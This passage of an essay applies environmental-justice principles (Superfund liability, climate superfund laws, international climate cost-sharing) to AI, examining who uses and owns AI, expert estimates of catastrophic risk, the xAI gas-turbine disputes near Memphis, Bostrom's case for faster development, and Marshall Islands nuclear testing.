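This is a strong argument for helping the victims, but a weaker one for making taxpayers bear the cost permanently. A government can pay for clean water now and try to recover the money later from anyone more closely connected to the harm. Caney also asks more of people whose wealth came about unjustly, because they cannot object that they are entitled to all of it. This is reasonable in principle, but officials would struggle to trace the history of every fortune.

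### Superfund

Under the Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980, the government can charge four groups for cleanup. EPA's *Triggering Superfund Liability* lists them as a site's current owners and operators, its owners and operators when the waste was dumped, the companies that produced the waste or arranged its disposal, and transporters who chose the site.

Liability under the Superfund law is unusually hard to escape, as EPA's *Superfund Liability* explains. It is retroactive, so it covers dumping from before 1980. It is strict, so a company can be liable even if it was careful or followed the standards of its industry. It is also joint and several, so one party may have to pay for the entire clean-up if nobody can separate the harm that each one did. According to the EPA, the government doesn't even have to prove that a particular company's waste leaked, only that the company sent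 the same type of waste to the site.

In the example, the successor could owe $32 million for the clean-up and the new water supply after the old company's $2 million ran out, merely because it now owns the land. Buyers who investigate land properly before purchase may have a defence. The claim would not include the $6 million for people who fell ill, because Superfund does not compensate individuals for illness. Those who fell ill would have to sue separately.

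This is harsh on the successor, which dumped nothing. The practical case for joint liability is that it gives the company that pays first a reason to find the others and make them contribute, so the public does not have to wait while the government works out each party's share. Wiggin and Dana's guide notes that the companies' disputes over these shares have often led to long and expensive lawsuits.

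A trust fund covers the cost of cleaning up when the government can't find the liable parties or they can't pay, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Taxes on chemicals and petroleum originally supplied much of its money. They expired at the end of 1995, and the fund came to depend mainly on general tax revenue. Congress revived the chemicals tax from July 2022, at twice its old rates, and the petroleum tax from January 2023. The petroleum tax is now at least 16.4 cents a barrel and rises with inflation. The EPA (2025) reports that it committed just over $1 billion to clean-ups in the 2023 fiscal year.

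The tax roughly follows both the polluter-pays and beneficiary-pays principles, because it charges the industries whose products became much of the waste, and they can pass some of the cost on to customers. But a careful new company pays the same rate as one that dumped waste in the past. The American Chemistry Council argues that the tax puts American manufacturers at a disadvantage, and members of Congress introduced bills to repeal the chemicals tax in 2025. If Congress repeals it, taxpayers will bear more of the cost, as they did after 1995.

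### State climate superfund laws

In 2024 Vermont and New York passed laws that apply the Superfund idea to climate change. New York's law covered fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases from 2000 to 2024. According to ESG Dive, they would have paid the state a total of $75 billion over 25 years to help it prepare for climate change. Each company would have paid according to its share of emissions, which is gentler than joint liability. A company with 4 per cent of the emissions covered would have owed $3 billion, or $120 million a year.

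The law treated the companies that extract and refine fuel as the polluters, not the drivers and power stations that burn it. There are good reasons for this. The companies are few, made large profits, and could not claim ignorance by 2000. But people who bought the fuel also chose to burn it and benefited from it. The companies' share is easier to justify if the state considers their gains and ability to pay as well as their part in causing the emissions.

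West Virginia led 22 states in challenging New York's climate superfund law, with support from the federal government. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the law. She saw almost no difference between it and New York City's earlier lawsuit against oil companies, which an appeals court had rejected in 2021 (Holland & Knight, 2026). She also held that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy. On 23 September, in a separate case brought by the federal government, Judge P. Kevin Castel permanently blocked the law on similar grounds (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*).

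Both rulings were about who has the authority to charge the companies for New York's climate costs. Neither judge found that the costs were imaginary or that charging the companies would be unfair. Congress could make oil companies pay for past emissions, as it made chemical companies pay for past dumping, but a state apparently cannot. The cases against Vermont were still undecided when Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* reviewed them.

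### Sharing the cost of climate change between countries

Shue argued in 1999 that the common principles of fairness all implied that rich industrial countries should pay first for climate change, because they had caused most of the problem, gained most from the activities that caused it and could best afford to deal with it. At the contaminated site, however, the polluter, the beneficiaries and the richest party are all different.

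The principles now identify the same countries as the ones that should pay less often than they did. When China overtook the United States as the largest emitter, in about 2006, Caney pointed out that it still emitted only 4.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with 19.3 in the United States. China's emissions per person have since passed the European Union's, although Europeans remain richer on average. Diplomats use the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the idea that every country has a duty to act but rich ones should do more, though the phrase doesn't specify how much more. Stone (2004) notes that people apply it to other shared risks too, including threats to peace and public health.

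Who should pay also depends on what the money is for. Prevention stops harm before it happens, by cutting emissions or disposing of solvent safely. Adaptation protects people from harm that is already on its way, with a sea wall or a new water pipe. Compensation makes up for losses people have already suffered.

Caney argues that prevention should come first, because it costs less and because it is wrong to let people be hurt and plan to pay them later. Preventing a harm requires knowing what causes it, so even a rule based on ability to pay must identify the sources. Adaptation requires less information. To build a sea wall in Bangladesh, governments need to know what it will cost and who can afford it, but not whose emissions raised the sea. Compensation requires the most information, at least when it depends on blame, because the victim has to show who did the harm.

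The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, addressed this last kind of payment in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges unanimously found that general international law, as well as the climate treaties, requires states to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a state cannot escape all its duties by leaving a treaty. A state that breaches its duties may have to repair the damage, including by paying compensation, but the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses.

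The opinion is not binding, and it did not decide which states had broken their duties or what they owed. It makes claims for compensation more credible, but mainly for harm from emissions that a state should have prevented. A country that needs sea walls because of emissions from the 1890s will have a better case if it appeals to what richer countries gained from those emissions and what they can afford to pay now.

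## Who gains from AI and who is exposed to its risks

Researchers can estimate the gains from AI because people already use it and profit from it, but estimates of the catastrophic risk rest on judgement because no AI catastrophe has happened. With climate change, researchers can measure both who emitted the greenhouse gases and where the sea is rising.

An exposure disparity is a difference between groups in the risk they face. A burden-benefit disparity is a difference in how much they gain from an activity relative to the risk it puts on them. Suppose a programmer in California and a farmer in Malawi face the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, but only the programmer gains from AI. There is then a large burden-benefit disparity between them but no exposure disparity.

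### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in each period. The second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition. The Global North is roughly the rich industrial countries, and the Global South is the rest.

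| | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the global North and South has widened in percentage points, which is why Microsoft describes the South as falling behind. But use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025, so the North's rate has stayed at nearly 1.8 times the South's. The averages also imply that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, so about two-thirds of AI users live in the South. The South must include China to be that large, so its share of users doesn't show how common AI use is in the poorest countries.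 In some of the least developed countries, fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The rate early in 2026 was 31.3 per cent in the United States and 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates.

These are estimates from data that Microsoft's products collect, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. A person who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day, so the figures probably understate the gap in benefits. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies.

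Internet access explains part of the gap. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the same proportion of its internet users tried AI as now, its rate of AI use early in 2026 would have been about 21 per cent instead of 15.4, closing roughly half the gap. The estimate is generous because people still offline tend to be poorer and might use AI less.

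Language is another barrier. Microsoft found lower use in Malawi and Laos even after allowing for income and internet access. But this barrier can fall quickly. Twelve of the 15 economies where use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, including Laos. Microsoft attributes the growth partly to better performance in Asian languages.

### Who owns it

Ownership of AI is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its list covered only a small part of the world's total, but Oxford researchers found a similar pattern that year, with only about 30 countries having data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies also make most of the leading models.

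Profits go to shareholders, and few people own many shares. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that American households own. Worldwide, the *World Inequality Report 2026* estimated that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of all personal wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent.

Concentrated ownership of AI companies does not by itself show that shareholders get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. AI could be different if a few companies can keep prices high.

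### What poorer countries gain

The best evidence that people in poorer countries can benefit from AI comes from trials. In 2024 World Bank researchers ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which pupils practised English with a chatbot, helped by a teacher. Pupils offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who were not on a test of English, digital skills and AI knowledge, a large effect for a school programme. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

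People can also benefit without using AI themselves. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, many of whom would not appear in Microsoft's figures. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages instead of building the most advanced models. Companies such as DeepSeek in China help by releasing models that anyone can download and adapt, although a clinic, for example, still needs electricity and either a computer that can run the model or a connection to one elsewhere. A country can have many of these benefits without anyone building the far more capable systems that worry researchers most.

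### How likely a catastrophe is

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by about 30 governments, does not give a probability of catastrophe. In the February 2026 edition, the experts wrote that specialists disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI. They judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving at them. They also noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since February.

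Other researchers have asked for numbers.

| Who estimated | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.4% (median) |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% (median) |
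| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | "Dangerous capabilities" cause a catastrophe by late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed widely. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The last estimate comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and showed them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. Five, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10 per cent even with practical precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths,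 more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. A hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death. The risks also overlap, so one cannot add the figures together.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a well-known sceptical case. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that people will have time to correct mistakes. They also argue that nobody should base policy on probabilities of extinction, because there are no similar past events to count and no agreed theory to calculate from.

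The second argument is a good reason to distrust any single number in the table, but not to think the risk is low, because an unknown probability is not necessarily small. The tournament also gives some reason to doubt the lowest estimates. Its organisers later reviewed the participants' forecasts of AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate its dangers, though they could still be right about extinction.

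### Who would be hurt

Whether some groups are more exposed than others depends on the kind of catastrophe. If people lost control of AI and it killed everyone, no group would be safer than another. In catastrophes that some people survive, how much each group suffers depends on whether it has hospitals, vaccines, savings and a working government.

Past pandemics are the best guide to an engineered one. In 2006 Christopher Murray and colleagues studied death records from the 1918–20 influenza pandemic and found that death rates varied more than thirtyfold between places, and that income explained much of the difference. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96 per cent of them in developing countries.

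Covid-19 followed a more complicated pattern. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

| Countries by income | Share of world population (approximate) | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 53% |
| Low | 9% | 4% |

The poorest countries had a smaller share of Covid-19 deaths than of the world's population, mainly because the disease mostly killed older people and their populations are young. Few of them keep complete death records, so the estimate for them is rough. Among infected people of the same age, those in developing countries were about twice as likely to die. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.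 A young population, the poorest countries' one advantage, would not protect them from a pathogen that killed the young as readily as the old.

Official measures of preparedness are a poor substitute for this evidence. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index but then had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates of any rich country.

The harm from cyberattacks on infrastructure could be distributed differently again. Rich countries are more exposed because they rely more on services that an attack could cut off, such as mains electricity, but they also have more engineers, spare equipment and money to restore them. Middle-income countries may be worst placed, because they depend on digital systems but have fewer resources to repair them. In 2022 Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after criminals attacked the government's computers.

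### The turbines near Memphis

The data centres that train and run AI models have neighbours, so the usual siting standards apply to them directly. The best-documented dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), which runs its chatbot, Grok, in the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

*Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* is a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the project's opponents. According to the timeline, local officials negotiated with the company in private for months before announcing the first data centre in June 2024. xAI then installed gas turbines there without air permits. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, although the company had applied to run 15. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed more than 30 in use. The company removed the unpermitted turbines after the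 National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) threatened to sue, and in July the county approved the 15 that xAI had applied to run.

The company then began installing more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator had said the company needed no permit because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than a year. Residents first learned of the turbines from the noise in November 2025. According to SELC, the EPA stated in January 2026 that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Hundreds of people came to a hearing on a permanent plant of 41 turbines, and nobody spoke in favour. The state approved the plant three weeks later, in March.

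The NAACP sued in April. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the site had 27 turbines that could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The nearest homes are half a mile away and a primary school is a mile away (Earthjustice, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*). By October the company had added more turbines, and the plaintiffs' lawyers put the possible emissions at over 5,000 tons (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). These figures are potential emissions, not measurements of actual emissions or illness. The complaint describes the neighbours' race, but its legal claims are about missing permits. That choice is understandable, since private parties have been unable to sue under the federal disparate impact rules since 2001.

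The company has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines by July 2027 and is fitting them with pollution controls. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* states that local air quality meets or exceeds EPA standards. But according to the complaint, monitors in both counties have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years, although the EPA still lists the Mississippi county as meeting it. The company argued in court that an abrupt shutdown would stop Grok from working for hundreds of millions of users. The Justice Department intervened on the company's side and called the power supply important to national defence (Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown*, 2026).

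On 19 October 2026 the court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused the company's request to dismiss it, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the court was not bound by the state's advice (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can proceed, but Brown has not decided what penalties or controls, if any, to impose. The court had postponed an August hearing on whether to shut the turbines down while the case continues.

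Residents twice found out about turbines only after the company had installed them, which is a clear procedural failure. Whether the burden is racially disproportionate depends on the comparison. Southaven is about 39 per cent Black and neighbouring Horn Lake more than 50 per cent, far above the national figure of about 14 per cent. But Mississippi is about 37 per cent Black and the Memphis metropolitan area nearly half. The case for racial disproportion is stronger at the first data centre, which is near Boxtown, a historic and mostly Black neighbourhood. Counting the people who live within a fixed distance of each plant would give better evidence than figures for whole towns.

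AI projects also bring local benefits. Mississippi's governor expects a $20 billion investment to create thousands of jobs and hold down electricity rates, DeSoto County News reported. Memphis has set aside a quarter of its tax revenue from xAI for the communities nearest the company's facilities. The NAACP responded in its comments on the permit that the people breathing the pollution "are not the beneficiaries of the project" (NAACP).

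The Memphis case does not establish a national pattern. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) concludes that AI's environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, but it relies on a selective literature review and six interviews. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the United States, and the county collects a great deal of tax from them.

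Data centre pollution also calls for different remedies from catastrophic risk. Officials can measure smoke, require filters, or move the turbines, and a court can identify the people who breathe the smoke. But someone in Boxtown is no more exposed to loss of control over AI than someone in Lagos or San Francisco. Moving Colossus to an empty desert or running it entirely on clean power would help its neighbours but would not reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because it could still train a dangerous model.

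### Which claims the data support

There is strong evidence that people in richer countries use AI more, and that a small number of companies, countries and shareholders own most of it. The data do not show that poorer countries gain nothing or are falling further behind in relative terms. There is no evidence that poor people are more exposed to human extinction than rich people. Good but indirect evidence suggests that in an engineered pandemic, an infected person in a poor country would be more likely to die than one in a rich country, though total deaths would depend on the pathogen and the age of the population.

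A burden-benefit disparity is therefore easier to show than an exposure disparity. Someone who has never used AI faces the same risk of extinction as the owner of an AI company, but has so far benefited much less. The size of this disparity is uncertain because nobody knows how large the risk is, and it could shrink if AI produces cheap medicines or better harvests for people who never use it directly.

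## Applying fair distribution standards to a risk everyone shares

Residents who fight a landfill in a poor town usually object that they would bear the risk while people elsewhere got most of the benefit, and that nobody asked them. One can make a similar argument about advanced AI:

1. It is unjust to put a serious hazard on people who gain little from it and have no say over it.
2. Companies that develop the most advanced AI put a serious hazard on almost everyone alive.
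3. Many of those people gain little from this development and have no say over it.
4. The development is therefore unjust to those people in that way.

The conclusion is limited because an activity can be unjust to some people and still be worth doing. For example, a flood barrier that saves a city by sacrificing one village might be worth building. The conclusion also does not apply to everyone at risk, since an AI company's owner faces the same hazard but gains a great deal.

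Few writers have made this argument, and those who come close do so briefly. Natalie Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, argues that researchers misunderstand global catastrophic risks if they ignore global justice. She uses climate change as her worked example and lists AI among the risks that still need this kind of research. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, come closest. They call mass deaths "particularly unjust" when they happen in the Global South because of technology that mainly benefits the Global North, but they make the point in one sentence of a paper about six dangers.

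There is more work on who has a say. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, point out that the United States, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, China write AI rules that other countries have to accept. Abungu and colleagues add that a poor country could not easily enforce a ban of its own, because people could get around it and the data centres would often be abroad. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not protect the country from a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

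### Two groups and one risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI gives each person in group A $2,000 a year and each person in group B $20. In one case, both groups face a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. In another, the catastrophe is a pandemic, and group B's risk is three times group A's because group B has fewer hospitals and vaccines.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
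| Case 1: risk of death | 1% | 1% | None |
| Case 1: yearly gain per percentage point of risk | $2,000 | $20 | 100 times |
| Case 2: risk of death | 1% | 3% | 3 times |
| Case 2: yearly gain per percentage point of risk | $2,000 | $6.67 | 300 times |

There is no exposure disparity in the first case, but the burden-benefit disparity is a hundredfold. In the second case there are both.

The hundredfold figure depends on measuring gains in dollars. If people in group A earn $80,000 a year and people in group B earn $800, both groups gain 2.5 per cent of their income. Economists often assume that equal percentage rises do people about equal good, and on that assumption the two groups benefit about equally. If people in group B earn $8,000 instead, they gain 0.25 per cent and the disparity is tenfold.

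The ratio also doesn't show whether the risk is worth taking. American agencies that write safety rules value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a 1 per cent risk of death worth more than $100,000. Group A would need over 50 years of gains to make up for that. "Gain little" in the first premise can therefore mean gaining less than other people or gaining too little to justify the risk. If each person in group B were paid another $1,980 a year, they would no longer gain less than group A, but both groups would still gain too little to justify the risk.

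The same risk to each person can also lead to different outcomes. If a polluter gives each of a million people a 1 per cent risk of fatal cancer, about 10,000 will die. A 1 per cent chance of extinction gives each person the same odds, but 99 times out of 100 nobody dies. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two camps on such risks among contractualists, who ask which principles people could reasonably reject. One judges each person's chances beforehand, which would make the two cases alike. The other considers the complaints of those who end up harmed, which makes the polluter's case worse because some people will almost certainly be harmed.

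### No site and no target

A city can spread its landfills across districts, but an AI system that killed everyone would reach every district. Lotteries, veto chips and fair-share formulas would therefore leave everyone with the same risk. The environmental justice argument about AI does not depend on where the hazard is sited, because it concerns the decision to create it. The companies that train the models and the governments that allow it make that decision. Environmental campaigners object to the same kind of decision when they call for less waste instead of landfills in different places.

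Unlike a waste company's executives, who can live far from the landfill, AI developers face the risk of extinction themselves. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not entitle them to impose that risk on others. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver would die too, but would still be wrong to jump without asking the passengers.

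Nobody is choosing the victims of an AI catastrophe by race, either. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, but it does require one group to suffer more than another, and in an extinction no group would. The charge of racial discrimination therefore does not apply to extinction risk, although the gains from AI do follow older inequalities between countries. The first premise doesn't mention race, so a poor white town beside a landfill could also appeal to it.

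### When equal exposure makes everyone worse off

In the second case, a government could remove the exposure disparity by raising group A's risk to 3 per cent. More people would die and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a good objection to any standard that requires only equal risk, since such a standard would be met even if everyone faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

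Environmental justice campaigners have rarely wanted merely equal risk, because they want less risk for everyone. A better standard would first limit the risk that anyone may face and then address differences below that limit. For extinction, the limit matters most because everyone's risk is the same.

### A disputed probability

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way officials measure lead in the air. If that chance is negligible, the second premise is false. Häggström accepts that some chances are too small to object to, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses can produce absurd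 results.

The best reply is Häggström's argument that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, because they create the risk. Acting before the odds are known has legal support. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

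Pollution disputes, such as those in Warren County and around Mexico's battery recyclers, often began with poor measurements too. Officials could have measured the pollution in both places, but nobody can run the AI experiment many times and count the catastrophes. This uncertainty makes the second premise less secure than it would be for a smelter, but it doesn't make the gamble fair, because people can have a complaint about a risk whose size nobody knows.

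### What the poor stand to gain

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if it succeeded. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

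Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour moving faster. People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom finds that they still have fewer expected years left than people in rich countries.

This objection is the most serious because it challenges the claim that the poor gain little. A 1 per cent risk of immediate death shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about five months. If AI medicine added six months to the average life in Malawi, a farmer there with 40 years left would still have a slightly longer life expectancy overall.

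The objection depends on the farmer receiving the medicine, but Bostrom leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries. Abungu and colleagues expect rich countries to capture most of them, and automation to take away poor countries' main advantage, cheap labour. The objection can still hold even if the farmer is unlikely to benefit. If the farmer had only a one-in-ten chance of a 1,400-year life and would otherwise live another 40 years, the average would be 176 years, and the same formula would justify a 77 per cent risk of death.

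That result is a reason to distrust the formula. As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His models support more caution when they include this aversion to risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth, and its results are similarly sensitive. Almost no risk is acceptable if extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, but much more is acceptable if it loses its value slowly.

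The simple formula also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, in many of his models the best choice is to pause for months or a few years after the technology exists. Someone who would accept building superintelligence can therefore still object to skipping the safety work. Bostrom warns, however, that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

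If poor people could count on a large share of the benefits, the third premise would be half wrong, and their remaining complaint would be that nobody consulted them. Whether they can depends partly on what companies and governments do, so the argument is stronger against AI development with no plan for sharing the gains.

### People not yet born

Toxic waste can harm people who live near it long after the company that left it has gone. Extinction would prevent future people from being born, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong a person who never exists. Standards that compare people's shares do not fit this case, because people who never exist have no shares to compare.

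Fair distribution standards fit future generations better if some people survive an AI catastrophe, because later generations would inherit a poorer or less free world without having gained from the AI that caused it. But if AI succeeds, future people may gain the most from it, so counting them does not clearly favour caution. Häggström sympathises with arguments from future generations but now considers them an impractical detour, since the deaths of everyone alive would be bad enough. Abungu and colleagues observe that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations in many African and other traditions. That gives people alive today a reason to object that does not depend on the rights of the unborn.

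### Valuing lives by income

The memo issued under Lawrence Summers's name measured the cost of pollution by lost wages, so harm to poor people counted for less. A cost-benefit analysis of AI could do the same. Suppose analysts value the lives of the one billion people in group A at $10 million each, and the lives of the seven billion people in group B at $100,000 each because they are poorer. The loss of group A would count as $10,000 trillion and the loss of group B as $700 trillion. Including group B, which is seven-eighths of the world's people, would add only 7 per cent to the loss counted for group A.

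This might change little for extinction. A safeguard that removed a 1 per cent risk for everyone would be worth up to $100 trillion for group A alone, and it would protect group B too. The harm comes in catastrophes that some people survive. Suppose a vaccine stockpile cost $5,000 a person and cut each person's risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The analysts would value that reduction at $200,000 for a person in group A and $2,000 for a person in group B, so they would buy the stockpile for the rich but not for the poor, who need it more.

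Studies that treat the world as one decision-maker have a related fault. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what a single "social planner" would accept for the whole population. This is a reasonable way to compare growth with risk, but it does not show whether the people who bear the risk also benefit from the growth. It resembles the test that a policy passes if its winners could compensate its losers, whether or not they do.

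Bostrom also takes into account that poor people have fewer years to lose, which sounds like the memo's point about prostate cancer. But he counts years of life rather than wages, and he gives extra weight to the worst off.

### Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, with a combined power about 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). For most of that time the islands were a UN trust territory, and the United States had a duty to protect the islanders' health.

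In 1946 American officials asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". The Bikinians reportedly starved on the first atoll they were moved to. The United States declared Bikini habitable in 1968 and some of them went home, but it moved them out again in 1978 when tests found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies.

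The largest test, Castle Bravo, dropped fallout on inhabited atolls in March 1954. The United States took two or three days to evacuate some of them and never evacuated Ailuk, because officials thought the likely health risk didn't justify the effort. Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests that May, and the United States exploded another bomb the following week. It carried out 49 more tests after a second petition in 1956.

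Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, reports that even on the "low exposure" atolls, average radiation doses to the thyroid were 60 per cent higher than among the people evacuated from Pripyat, near Chernobyl, and about double the average in the American counties most exposed to tests in Nevada. US government scientists have estimated that the Marshall Islands tests would cause between 170 and 500 extra cancers among the Marshallese. The same rate in the United States in the 1950s would have meant two to six million extra cancers, equal to roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the population.

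The American representative told the UN in 1954 that no other place under US jurisdiction would have been safer for some of these tests. This is an argument from efficient location. Testing there may have limited the number of people harmed, but it put a very large burden on a very small population. The United States gained the weapons. If those weapons prevented a world war, the islanders benefited too, but so did everyone else, and most people did not have to leave their homes.

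| Payment | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for the Marshall Islands, 1986 | $150 million | Part of a settlement of all claims; empty by 2009 |
| Damages assessed by the islands' Nuclear Claims Tribunal | $2.3 billion | No claimant has received the full amount |
| All US payments, by the US government's account | About $850 million | Includes payments made before 1986 |
| Further fund, under the renewed agreement | $700 million | For the whole nuclear legacy; no system for individual claims yet |
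| US programme for people harmed at home, 1990 onwards | Over $2.9 billion | No cap; $100,000 for each eligible person living downwind of tests |

These figures come from the UN report and *Uncompensated Harm* (2026), in which Pollen, Kanhoush and colleagues see the gap between the two programmes as a sign that foreign victims have less power than domestic ones. The totals are not directly comparable, because the American programme also pays uranium workers and covers a much larger population. The difference in legal rights is clearer. An eligible American is entitled to payment, while the 1986 agreement barred Marshallese people from suing and left them to share a fund that ran out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Deal on Nuclear Testing Impacts* notes that the agreement released the United States from further liability before the tribunal had valued the damage.

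The nuclear tests also created a risk that everyone shared. AFP's *They poisoned us* quotes an anthropologist who says that every living person has radioactive isotopes from the tests in their bones. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* estimates that the tests will eventually cause two million or more extra cancer deaths worldwide, though people near the test sites were harmed most.

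An AI-enabled pandemic could follow the same pattern, putting everyone at some risk and a few people at much greater risk. The precedent is a reason not to accept a promised benefit to mankind as an answer to people who bear more than their share of the risk. It is less useful for judging extinction risk, because the people who made the decision would die with everyone else.

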